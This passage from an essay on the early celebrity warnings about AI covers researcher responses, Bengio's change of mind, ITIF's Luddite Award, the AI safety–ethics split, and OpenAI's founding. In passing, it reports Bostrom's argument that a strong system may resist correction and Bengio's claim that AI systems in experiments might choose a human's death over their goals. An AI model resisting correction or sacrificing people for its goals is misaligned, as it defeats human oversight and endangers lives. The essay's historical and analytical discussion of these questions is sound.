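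These figures can't rule out that the warnings put some people off. Investment might have quadrupled if Musk had not compared AI to summoning a demon, and the figures would not show a student who chose physics instead. But Bengio and LeCun feared a third AI winter, and more than a decade after the warnings, there hasn't been one. The celebrities deserve little credit for this, since better image and speech recognition gave investors and students plenty of reasons to be interested.

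Bengio's fear of violence is harder to assess, because a single attacker could prove him right years later. Galanos does report death threats against one prominent researcher, Fei-Fei Li, who ran AI research for Google's cloud business. The threats appeared on Chinese message boards after Google agreed to work on a military drone project. The dispute was about weapons and had no obvious connection to superintelligence.

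### Did the speakers know enough?

The easiest complaint to make was that the celebrities lacked expertise. In May 2015 the writer Ramez Naam, who had managed AI researchers, pointed out that Musk, Hawking and Gates were not AI researchers and had not, as far as he knew, worked substantially with AI. His blog post, *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?*, answered them with quotations from AI researchers, including LeCun. Some people had asked what would stop a superintelligent machine from reprogramming itself to remove its safeguards, and LeCun replied that most of them were "not themselves A.I. researchers, or even computer scientists".

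Reporters sometimes made the researchers sound more scornful than they were. Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, an interview with Ng from February 2015, begins by describing Musk and Hawking as unfamiliar with current technology and adds that "you can practically hear him facepalming". The reporter imagined that reaction, and in the quoted reply Ng discusses the technology without mentioning the two men's qualifications. Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) dismissed the subject as a panic, but LeCun told its writer that Musk's comparison with nuclear weapons was "exaggerated, but also misinterpreted".

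Researchers reacted similarly to other eminent outsiders. When the former American secretary of state Henry Kissinger warned about AI in 2018, Etzioni asked on Twitter whether he would like "to hear my thoughts about the Vietnam War". LeCun thought that people used to power worried about robots taking over "because it's their job to 'take over'". He also suggested that so few researchers took part in these debates because serious scientists avoided speculating about the future to protect their credibility. This left the subject to people who risked less by discussing it, and researchers then complained about those people.

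Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, answered Naam the same month with a list of his own. He limited it to highly cited professors at good universities and well-respected scientists in industry, and required each to have made several strong statements about extreme risk from AI or its rapid arrival. The list included Russell, Legg and Shanahan, as well as Richard Sutton, co-author of the most widely used textbook on reinforcement learning, and Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks.

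Alexander's list refuted the claim that only outsiders took the subject seriously. It could not show how many researchers agreed with the outsiders, because he had gone looking for people who did. His criteria also let in people who expected superintelligence but did not fear it, such as the roboticist Hans Moravec, who regarded intelligent machines as humanity's rightful heirs. Hinton, Bengio, LeCun and Ng were missing, so a young deep learning researcher could have read the list and still concluded that the leaders of the field were unworried.

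Alexander thought the two sides were closer than the dispute suggested. The sceptics mostly said that human-level AI was far off and that banning research would be stupid, and the people who worried about AI risk agreed. Both sides also thought that a few bright people should start on the problem. In *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, Krakovna (2015) similarly wrote that researchers "agree that hype is bad and research into potential risks is good". As a co-founder of FLI, she had good reason to look for agreement, but Ng's remarks support her. According to Fortune (2016), he told a conference in March 2016 that he did not object to a committee on the danger, "but I don't want to be on it".

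AI expertise was also less relevant to some of the questions than the researchers implied. Building a good image classifier takes great skill, but it does not teach anyone how fast the technology will advance or how governments and criminals will use it. Bengio himself made a similar point in his 2023 *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*. He asked experts to estimate the chance of a catastrophe in stages and told them that this required background in several fields, "not just in AI".

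### Was the danger too far away?

Ng objected that nothing useful could be done about the problem yet. *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, a forum post whose title refers to "unfriendly AI", quotes his February 2015 interview. Ng said overpopulation on Mars might be a terrible problem in a few hundred years, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". He thought some AI might turn evil in hundreds or perhaps thousands of years, and did not know how to work productively on something so distant.

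In September 2015, Ng gave a technical reason in Fortune (2015). Nearly all of AI's recent successes came from supervised learning, where people give a system many examples of an input and the correct output, such as a photograph and the word "cat", and it learns to produce the output from the input. Ng called this a very narrow form of learning. People also learn a great deal by looking at the world without anyone labelling it for them, and he thought researchers hadn't found the right ideas for getting computers to do the same.

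This was a reasonable description of AI in 2015, but it was soon outdated. Large language models get most of their knowledge by predicting the next word in ordinary text, which nobody has to label. Ng's claim that no one could do productive work on safety was proved wrong even sooner. Sixteen months after the interview, Amodei and his co-authors published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which proposed experiments that researchers could start at once.

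Etzioni thought the popular fear was confused as well as premature. In a passage Naam quoted, he objected that it "equates intelligence with autonomy", as if a clever enough machine would develop a will of its own and choose its own goals. This objection works against *The Terminator* but is weak against Bostrom's argument, since his paper clip machine needs no free will. Bengio also rejected Etzioni's distinction in his 2023 FAQ, pointing out that most systems trained by reinforcement learning already have goals and that programmers had easily turned ChatGPT into an agent that pursues goals.

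In 2016, Etzioni complained in MIT Technology Review that Bostrom relied on surveys of AI researchers for his predicted dates. Etzioni ran his own survey asking when superintelligence would arrive, and 67.5% of respondents chose "more than 25 years". He called this "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts regarded AI as a threat to humanity.

Russell was among those who had answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey. In their reply in MIT Technology Review, he and Dafoe objected that Etzioni had never asked anyone whether AI was a threat. Bostrom had asked this in a survey of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, and more than half of those who replied thought there was at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". The dates in the two surveys also agreed fairly well, since more than half of Bostrom's respondents put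 the chance of human-level AI within 25 years below 50%. Dafoe and Russell suggested that Etzioni could as easily have used the headline that 75% of experts considered superintelligent AI inevitable.

Dafoe and Russell made the stronger argument. A person can expect a disaster in 40 years and still consider it a threat, as many people do with climate change. They also recalled that Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine" in September 1933. Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction less than 24 hours later. This example shows only that experts can be badly wrong, and plenty of other technologies arrived late or never. Researchers who took the subject seriously may also have been more likely to fill in Bostrom's survey, which would have skewed its results.

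Etzioni's answer was friendlier than his article. He apologised for quoting an anonymous researcher who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said he had already apologised to Bostrom by email. Although the two sides disagreed about how to read a survey, he agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, and he considered this a major concern.

Ng's estimate of hundreds or thousands of years was never typical of the field. In December 2014 Muehlhauser wrote for the World Economic Forum that top AI scientists strongly expected machines to be able to do most human jobs this century, although they found it very hard to say when. Reporters who wanted a response to Musk tended to quote researchers with unusually long timelines.

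Progress has since been faster than nearly everyone expected. In 2015 *Popular Science* printed an unattributed pull quote to the effect that researchers would be baffled if they could soon build a machine as intelligent as a mouse. LeCun told the magazine that human-level AI was a very difficult goal, if not a hopeless one. Less than eight years later ChatGPT could write fluently on almost any subject, and by 2026 people were using AI systems to write software and prove new theorems.

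The celebrities were not especially good forecasters either. Gates spoke of a few decades, and he and Bostrom may both have allowed too much time. The past decade has undermined the claim that researchers could safely leave the problem for later, but it has not settled whether people will lose control of advanced AI, which was the danger the celebrities warned about.

### Bengio changes his mind

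In 2023 Bengio became one of the best-known people warning about AI. That August, in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he explained how this had happened. For most of his career he gave little thought to the harm his research might do, because the results were so far from human abilities. He later read a draft of Russell's 2019 book, *Human Compatible*, and understood its argument for concern, but he carried on as before, "somehow looking the other way". He thought it was good that some people studied AI safety and was happy to leave it to them.

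When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures. He found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed by how well it used language. GPT-4 then reasoned noticeably better, apparently without any fundamental change in design. Bengio had been working for over two years on a way to improve reasoning in neural networks, and he realized he might be helping to close the remaining gap to human-level AI. He had expected human-level AI to take decades or centuries, but now gave it 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence.

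He found this painful to accept. Time calls his reaction to ChatGPT "visceral", which makes it sound more sudden than his own account does, but both say that he took the winter and much of the spring to adjust. He wrote that he had a 20-month-old grandchild and that on some days he wished he could brush the thoughts away. He also suspected that researchers avoid such thoughts because they want to believe that their work is good. In his FAQ, he gave a sceptic's argument for waiting until people know what superhuman AI looks like, and replied that he "used to think exactly like this".

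Bengio does not mention Musk, Hawking or Gates in his account of why his view changed. He says he held his earlier view because human-level AI seemed distant, existing systems were incompetent and nobody could design safety measures for a machine they couldn't yet describe. None of these reasons depends on who was giving the warning. The celebrities could still have delayed the change if their tone had led him to associate the subject with fear-mongering and stop listening, but Russell's book is close to a natural test of that. Russell, a respected colleague, made the case calmly and at length, and Bengio accepted the argument without changing what he worked on. If the celebrities' tone had been the main obstacle, the book should have had more effect.

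Bengio himself stresses that people are not always good judges of their own motives. He may have taken less interest in the argument in 2015 because Musk was making it, and forgotten this by 2023. He wrote that ridiculing other people's views as science fiction was incompatible with an open mind, perhaps partly in criticism of his younger self. But Musk's involvement did not stop him from signing a letter in spring 2023 that called for a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. FLI had organised the letter, and Musk had signed it too.

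The case that the celebrities hastened the change is even weaker. Bengio wrote in 2023 that he had been interested in the topic for about a decade, which would date his interest to roughly the time of the warnings, but he doesn't say what prompted it. The celebrities could also have hastened the change through Russell, who received one of the grants that Musk largely funded. That would be an effect of Musk's money, though, and Russell was raising the problem before the grants existed, so he would probably have written his book anyway.

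LeCun heard the same warnings as Bengio in 2014 and 2015, signed the same open letter, and later shared the Turing Award with him and Hinton. After the other two had changed their minds, LeCun called the predictions of doom "preposterously ridiculous" in an article excerpted by The Living Library. Exposure to Hawking and Musk can't explain why he and Bengio disagree. They drew different conclusions from language models that both understood very well.

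Bengio has since had some of the same experiences as the celebrities. In May 2023 a BBC headline reported that he felt "lost" over his life's work, which he says he never told the BBC or anyone else. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit with $30 million to develop safe AI that does not act as an agent. According to *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, it plans to train a system to model what is true instead of what a person would say or like to hear. That October Fortune (2025) quoted his claim that, in recent experiments, AI systems forced to choose between their goals and a human life might choose the person's death, a remark he would probably have worried about in 2015 because of its effect on his students.

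## Accusations of technophobia and of distraction from present harms

The warnings also drew political attacks from outside AI research. Advocates of new technology accused people who worried about superintelligence of opposing progress, while critics of discrimination accused them of overlooking the harm AI was already causing. Both groups named Musk, though neither needed to mention a celebrity to make its case.

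### The Luddite Award

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that wants governments to speed up innovation, gives an annual Luddite Award to whoever it thinks did most to hold innovation back. The award is named after the English workers who smashed mechanised looms in the early nineteenth century. On 21 December 2015, ITIF announced ten nominees and opened an online vote. It listed "alarmists" about an AI apocalypse first, including Musk and Hawking, and campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons second, again including Hawking. The other nominees included the paper industry, for opposing electronic labels, and the state of Wyoming, for outlawing citizen science.

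ITIF (2016) announced on 19 January that the AI alarmists had won with 27% of the vote. The think tank had picked the nominees and anyone could vote, so the result is a poor guide to public opinion. The Independent covered it the same day, in Bolton's *'Artificial intelligence alarmists' like Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking* (2016).

Musk was an odd winner. A year earlier, the main award had gone to the American states that stopped Tesla from selling cars directly to customers, according to ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those “Luddite” Awards*. Robert Atkinson, ITIF's president, admitted that neither Musk nor Hawking was personally a Luddite, and said it was hard to think of anyone who invested as much as Musk in advancing AI research, including research on safety. He objected to remarks like the one about summoning a demon. In a comment to CNET, quoted by ITIF, he said it was fine to ask for safe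 and responsible development, but "their tone scares people."

Bengio had complained about tone too, but Atkinson was more worried about the economy. He argued that frightened voters and politicians would support less AI research and adopt AI more slowly, which would mean lower productivity, fewer jobs and lower wages. He also thought the danger was remote, and in a passage of the nomination report quoted by Gizmodo, he put fully autonomous systems "more like a century than a decade" away. He warned that the campaign could cut off funding for AI research, except for work on controlling AI rather than enabling it. FLI was asking for money for such work. The signatories of the 2015 open letter had presented research on control as part of building AI well, but Atkinson treated it as competing with progress.

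Russell and Tegmark (2015) replied on 24 December, while the vote was still open, in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*. They pointed out that many of the world's leading AI experts had endorsed the research agenda ITIF was attacking. Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, founders of modern computing and control theory, had also thought that superhuman machines could be a problem for humanity. Russell and Tegmark argued that the word Luddite "has lost its meaning" if it applies to Turing, Wiener, Gates and Musk, whose company had landed a rocket only days before.

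The two men had good evidence for their claim about the leading experts, since Hinton, LeCun and Bengio had all signed the letter. Their claim that "thousands of AI researchers" supported the agenda is weaker, because it combines the January letter, which many people outside AI had signed, with the July letter on autonomous weapons, which someone could easily sign without caring about superintelligence. They also didn't answer Atkinson's complaint about tone or defend Musk's remark about the demon, which Atkinson objected to most.

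Russell and Tegmark replied to Atkinson's argument about funding that AI had attracted more investment than ever since the debate began, and that accidents threatened this investment more than warnings did. An accident like the automated stock market crash of 2010, they wrote, could destroy public confidence in AI and slow research far more than warnings would. They accused Atkinson of suggesting that researchers should hide potential risks to protect their budgets. This is a little unfair to him, since he had said that raising safety was appropriate, but it points to a weakness in his position. If researchers can discuss a danger only in a tone that alarms nobody, they may struggle to get anyone to act on it.

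No cancelled grant or changed law seems traceable to either the warnings or the Luddite label. ITIF returned to the subject in June 2016 and wrote of "a real risk" that policymakers would try to slow AI down, but its summary named none who had tried. Large technology companies spent roughly 3,000 times as much on AI that year as the whole AI safety field spent. The label also did not deter the field's most important new funder, Open Philanthropy, which made AI risk a major priority that same year. Atkinson kept up the campaign. His *EU Policymakers Should Ignore AI Concern Trolls* (2020) urged the European Union to favour rapid adoption, but the European Commission proposed its AI law the following year.

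Musk and Hawking made the award both newsworthy and easy to ridicule. ACM Ubiquity called the exercise "dumb". Musk built electric cars and rockets, which made him an implausible Luddite. An obscure philosopher who opposed some new technology would have fit the label better, but few people would have read about him.

### Crawford's essay

ITIF's June 2016 report listed five "myths" about AI, including that it would eventually exterminate humanity and that it would enable bias and abuse. ITIF saw both the people who feared superintelligence and the people who feared prejudiced algorithms as obstacles to progress. Less than three weeks later, Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, made clear that she did not see the two groups as allies.

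In her New York Times essay *Artificial Intelligence’s White Guy Problem*, Crawford wrote that warnings by "luminaries like Elon Musk and Nick Bostrom" had attracted millions of dollars and inspired many conferences. She called this hand-wringing a distraction from real problems. She argued that designers were already building sexism and racism into the systems that classify people and choose which adverts they see. For example, a system trained mostly on photographs of white people will be worse at recognising everyone else.

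Her most serious example in the New York Times came from an investigation published the month before by the news organisation ProPublica. American judges were using software that estimated how likely a defendant was to commit another crime. The software wrongly marked black defendants as high-risk about twice as often as white ones, and it made the opposite mistake about twice as often with white defendants. The company that made the software kept its formulas secret, so nobody outside the company could explain the difference, and judges had little means of checking a score before relying on it.

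In her closing passage, which Boing Boing quoted, Crawford wrote that the loudest voices on superintelligence belonged to affluent white men, and that perhaps the biggest threat they could imagine was "an artificially intelligent apex predator". For people who already faced discrimination, she wrote, "the threats are here."

Crawford's description of Musk, Gates, Hawking and Bostrom was fair, but it has no bearing on whether they were right, because a superintelligence that took the resources people need to live would not spare the poor. She did have a good point about priorities. Someone who will never have a judge consult his risk score can easily overlook the problem, and if he is famous, reporters may overlook it too. Her contrast would also have been weaker without Musk. Russell had been giving talks about the control of AI since 2013 without prompting a New York Times essay about his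 wealth.

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington who wrote an article with Crawford in *Nature* the same year, made the charge more personal. Stanford CIS's *Elon Musk's Freak-Out Over Killer Robots Distracts from Our Real AI Problems* quotes him as saying it was interesting to hear Musk talk about AI killing people "when a person died in a car he built that was self-driving". In *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2017), his guide for policymakers, Calo wrote that claims of an AI apocalypse came almost exclusively from people like Musk, Hawking and Bostrom, who had "no formal training in the field", a passage reproduced in Slashdot's *Why AI Won't Take Over The Earth*. He was wrong about who held the view, since Russell, Legg and Sutton had all spoken about extreme risks by then, but the people he named were the ones a policymaker was most likely to have heard of.

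### How AI safety and AI ethics grew apart

The two sets of concerns had not always been separate. FLI's 2015 list of research topics covered law, unemployment and ethics as well as superintelligence. The former doctoral student who remembered colleagues treating AI safety like a cult dates the start of the rift to about 2016, when more and more researchers thought that human-level AI was too far off to worry about and that the subject distracted from better ones. The student gives Crawford's essay as an example.

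People who study bias, accountability and other social effects of existing systems usually call their field AI ethics. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) trace the field to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science. They trace AI safety to the influence of effective altruism and to the worries of Bostrom and Yudkowsky, which "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" turned into a technical agenda. The two fields tend to explain the same failure differently. A safety researcher might ask whether the designers of the courtroom software had specified the wrong objective, while an ethics researcher would be more likely to ask whose history of arrests it had learned from and why a private company could keep its formula secret from a court.

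Each side also has a standing complaint about the other that doesn't depend on anything Musk or Hawking said. Ethics researchers say that work on speculative disasters takes money, talent and attention away from people who are suffering now. Engineers reply that calls for justice or inclusion are often too vague to build into a system.

To measure the separation, Roytburg and Miller collected 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and classified each by counting keywords from the two fields. Only 9.5% of the papers contained keywords from both, and about 83% of collaborations stayed within one field. More than 85% of the connections between the fields came from 5% of the papers. The boundary is not sharp, though, because 51% of authors with at least two papers had a mixed record by the same keyword count. The data also start five years after the celebrity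 warnings, so they can't show when the fields separated or whether fame contributed.

Superintelligence is easier to dramatise than a biased score, which would have helped it attract attention no matter who was speaking. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* quotes an academic who said that the wonderful stories in Tegmark's and Bostrom's books made the subject very easy to talk about, but that the greatest risk might lie elsewhere.

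The dispute intensified in 2023, when people within the field were giving the warnings. Hinton left Google to speak about the danger, and in May more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed a statement on the risk of extinction. Rolling Stone India, in an article featuring the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, described a "trend of powerful men in the industry speaking out" against technology they had just released. In June the editors of *Nature* told people to stop talking about tomorrow's doomsday when AI posed risks today. Their editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes, complained of "fearmongering narratives". Bengio, who had used almost the same word about the celebrities in 2015, was now giving warnings himself.

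Critics had also added a new accusation, which they could not have made against Hawking, that talk of extinction helped technology companies by making their products look powerful. The quarrel would probably have broken out in 2023 even if no celebrity had spoken in 2014, because by then the companies' own leaders were warning about extinction while selling the technology. At most, Musk and Hawking made it start earlier and gave early critics a convenient target.

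### Three experiments on distraction

For years both sides argued about distraction without testing it. In 2024, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants, none of whom took part twice. For the resulting paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), they recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

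Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about present harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. If reading about extinction distracts individuals from present harms, people who have just read about it should rate those harms as less serious.

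The headlines about extinction did make people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in both February and June. Their effect on ratings of present harms was much less clear:

| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
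| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Their likelihood | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Their impact | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

P is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they tested 69 hypotheses, and with that many tests a few striking results will turn up by chance. Only the first effect is clear by the usual standard of 0.05, and it goes against the distraction hypothesis, since reading about extinction made people more worried about present harms. The only result that supports the hypothesis, the fall in perceived impact in May, just misses that standard and disappeared in June.

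Participants were also more worried about present harms to begin with. They rated AI as more capable of causing these harms and more likely to do so, though they thought both kinds of harm would have about equally large effects.

The paper's title makes a stronger claim than its results support. In the text, Hoes and Gilardi write more cautiously that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, which leaves room for a small effect. Hoes told the University of Zurich, in *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". Some people on the safety side dropped the qualification. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* says that Hoes checked the claim about distraction and that it "simply is not true".

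The experiments count against the idea that readers have a fixed amount of worry and that Hawking's warnings used some of it up. But they tested people who had lived with ChatGPT for more than a year and had probably heard about both kinds of danger many times. In 2015 few newspaper readers had heard of algorithmic bias, so his warnings had less concern about it to displace but perhaps a better chance of preventing that concern from forming. Hoes and Gilardi also varied the message but not the messenger, and showing people five headlines in one sitting is a weak substitute for months of coverage.

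The larger difficulty is that a participant can rate both extinction and discrimination a ten, whereas a foundation can't spend the same million dollars twice and an editor has only one front page. Crawford was writing about money and conferences, which survey answers don't measure. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction. It accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

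### Money and attention in 2015

Musk's $10 million probably did not take money away from research on discrimination, since nothing suggests that he would otherwise have funded studies of biased sentencing software. Some of it even went to projects on jobs and weapons. It is more plausible that the grants drew researchers away from studying present harms, though this would not apply to applicants who merely relabelled work they already planned to do.

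The charge has more support when applied to the press. Reports on the open letter used old quotations from Musk and Hawking and passed over the nearer problems that Selman wanted to discuss, so the focus on celebrities did crowd present harms out of particular articles. Those harms probably stayed on the wider agenda, since the ProPublica investigation and Crawford's own essay both appeared in the next year and a half, and the organisers of the NIPS symposium had also emphasised such harms.

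Later events also count against a large effect on funding. Extinction received far more attention in 2023 than in 2015, yet that November ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms. Without the talk of extinction they might have given more, or they might have given less, since some may have wanted to correct the balance. A committee of Britain's House of Lords also resisted a shift in attention. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, it concluded that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, though it did not rule out a catastrophe.

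Present harms may even be the better way to interest the public in AI risk. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that messages about extinction have not led to sustained public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't connect the danger to their own lives. They find that concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health, and they checked this by testing messages on 1,063 people. If they are right, Hawking and Musk chose a subject that easily attracted newspaper coverage but was unlikely to move readers to act.

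## Musk's role in founding OpenAI and his later quarrels

In December 2015, fourteen months after he compared AI to a demon, Musk helped to found OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory. He co-chaired it with Sam Altman, who ran Y Combinator, a firm that invests in start-ups. According to *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (Metz, 2018), OpenAI's explicit goal was to create superintelligence with safeguards to keep it under control.

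OpenAI released ChatGPT seven years later and is now one of the leading AI developers. If its founding made a catastrophe more likely, that harm could easily outweigh any good from the celebrities' warnings and Musk's grants.

### Fear of Google

Musk traces OpenAI to an argument with Larry Page, one of Google's founders. At the 2026 trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI, he testified that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. By his account, reported in Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* (2026), Page said that would be fine as long as AI survived, and called him a "speciesist" for caring more about people. This is one side of a private conversation, told to a jury Musk was trying to persuade. But he certainly worried about Google, DeepMind's owner. In testimony reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he said Google had all the money,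 computers and talent for AI at the time.

The lawsuit also made many of the founders' emails public. The earliest message in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* is from Altman to Musk on 25 May 2015. Altman had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". He wrote that, in that case, it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a non-profit. Musk replied two hours later that the idea was probably worth a conversation.

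A month later Altman sent Musk a fuller plan, and Musk agreed to all of it. Seven to ten researchers would try to build the first general AI and use it to give individuals more power, which Altman considered the safest outcome. Musk, Gates, Moskovitz, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Altman would govern the project. Altman wanted safety to be "a first-class requirement". He also proposed holding back a letter about regulation until the laboratory was under way.

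By November the founders were drafting an announcement. Musk told Greg Brockman, an engineer who later became OpenAI's president, that $100 million would sound hopeless compared with what Google and Facebook were spending. He wanted to announce $1 billion and promised to cover "whatever anyone else doesn't provide". On 11 December, the day of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to everyone who had joined. He proposed raising each salary by $100,000 to $200,000 a year, and Musk offered to call anyone who seemed uncertain.

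Musk's fear focused on Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Brockman testified that at a dinner about AI with Musk and Altman, the first thing he remembered Musk asking was whether Hassabis was evil (Digitpatrox). In a February 2016 email, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be really bad news if the company won. Nando de Freitas, a senior DeepMind researcher at the time, has called most of the claims about DeepMind in the emails "absolute rubbish", according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk vs OpenAI is beyond any HBO show* (2024).

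In 2014 Musk warned about a machine that nobody could control, but a year later his emails were mostly about the wrong people controlling it. These dangers call for different responses, since a second laboratory might prevent a monopoly but would not by itself make a superintelligence obey anyone.

Musk testified that he came up with the idea for OpenAI, recruited the key people and provided all the initial funding. The published emails make the first claim doubtful, because they show that Altman proposed the laboratory and Musk replied in four words. The two may have discussed it earlier, but nothing in the emails suggests that they did.

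The AI safety field also had a part in this. A reader commenting on *OpenAI Email Archives* points out that Musk and Altman had both read *Superintelligence* and that each met Bostrom at least once in 2015. The essay *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* says that Musk started worrying after hearing Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's arguments. They had convinced him of the danger, but many people in the field disliked the conclusion he drew.

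### Alexander's case against open development

Scott Alexander published his objection, *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), six days after the launch. FLI put it on its website, although Musk was paying for most of FLI's grants. Alexander imagines that people in the 1920s discover how to make atomic bombs and worry that one country will control all the uranium. Their physicists therefore invent a bomb that anyone can build from the parts of a Ford Model T, but that usually destroys half the world if the builder makes a mistake. They post the instructions to every household. This prevents a monopoly, but both hemispheres are gone within a week.

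OpenAI's founders had said they would share their work. When an interviewer asked whether this would help a "Dr. Evil", Altman answered that many AIs, held by many people, would stop the occasional bad actor. Alexander thought they should worry more about developers who neglect safety. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests her system until she is confident it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who just wants to finish first and is faster because he skips the testing. Dr. Good can still win if most of the best researchers join her, but not if she publishes her results, because Dr. Amoral can then download them and switch the machine on while she is still testing.

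Alexander's argument depends on two assumptions. The first is a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from well below human ability to far above it in a very short time. He thought this plausible because evolution took millions of years to produce the first hominids, while getting from spears to nuclear weapons took only tens of thousands more. Once researchers had the basic principles, they might get the rest of the way by adding computing power. The second is that a powerful system is hard to control. A strong system has many more options than a weak one, so tests on the weak one may reveal little about it. The strong system may also resist correction, as Bostrom had argued.

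If both assumptions are false, and AI improves slowly and stays obedient, open research does little harm, but Alexander thought it would do little good either. Microsoft once seemed likely to dominate computing through Windows, but competitors overtook it, and governments can break up companies that become too powerful. He thought even rule by a single company would be much less bad than extinction. He concluded that the founders were risking the whole species to avoid a smaller danger that they had not clearly described.

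On 2 January 2016, someone whose name is redacted in the court papers sent Musk a link to the essay and warned that openness might increase the danger. Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, replied within the hour. He accepted that if a hard takeoff happened and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous. He therefore thought OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He added that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being, at least for recruitment, and Musk answered "Yup".

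Sutskever's reply answers much of Alexander's objection, but it makes the founders look less honest. Three weeks earlier, Altman had told the public that everything the group developed would be available to everyone. Brockman was more candid in March 2016, when he proposed telling *Wired* that it might be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. OpenAI later kept its strongest models to itself. By 2022, Altman also saw openness as a way to hinder competitors. In an email to the board quoted by Willison (2026), he suggested releasing a small language model before a rival did, partly because it would make it "harder for new efforts to get funded".

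The hard takeoff has not happened so far. AI has improved very quickly since 2015, but over years rather than weeks, and several companies have systems of similar ability. Alexander's essay has held up better on competition. He had heard from people in the field that rival teams were moving faster than anyone had expected. OpenAI looked to him like an act of desperation by people who no longer believed a careful group could keep up.

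### Yudkowsky's charge

Yudkowsky was much harsher. In 2021 he wrote on Twitter that OpenAI's launch had trashed humanity's chances of survival by destroying a "nascent spirit of cooperation". He added that nobody involved had done anything else of comparable importance in their lives, so in Musk's case the launch would outweigh his electric cars, his reusable rockets and the $10 million gift.

In another remark, which Quotewise reproduces without its original source, Yudkowsky says that OpenAI came out of a conference on the risk of an AI disaster. He thought the founders had misunderstood the problem, which was "that nobody knows how to build the thing", not that a secret elite might get AI. He probably means the Puerto Rico conference, where Musk and Sutskever were guests. The conference may have brought some of the founders together, but Altman's first email came more than four months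 later, so it is a stretch to say that the conference produced OpenAI.

Readers of LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, debated the charge in *How to think about and deal with OpenAI*. One of them explained in some detail how the launch could have done harm:

- Two leading laboratories find it harder to agree to slow down than one laboratory does to slow itself down.
- OpenAI encouraged the belief that researchers ought to publish everything, which could put pressure on a careful laboratory at the worst moment.
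- OpenAI published its methods for building large language models, along with the "scaling laws" that predict how much a model improves with more data and computing power. This showed other companies a way to make money and drew them in.

The same commenter conceded that more laboratories would probably have appeared anyway and that the discoveries would have come eventually. In the commenter's view, OpenAI did harm by making both happen sooner, which left less time for safety research.

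It is uncertain how much cooperation there was to destroy. DeepMind's founders had helped to plan the Puerto Rico conference, and Tallinn had spent years building trust with them. De Freitas's complaint that DeepMind had opened its laboratories to Musk and others, and that "they abused our openness", also fits Yudkowsky's story. But Musk already distrusted Page and Hassabis, so any cooperation that depended on him was fragile. Google also had shareholders to answer to. Nobody has pointed to a promise by DeepMind or Google before December 2015 to slow down or to share control of a powerful system. OpenAI probably spoiled friendly relationships that might have led to an agreement, rather than an existing agreement.

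### A race that was coming anyway

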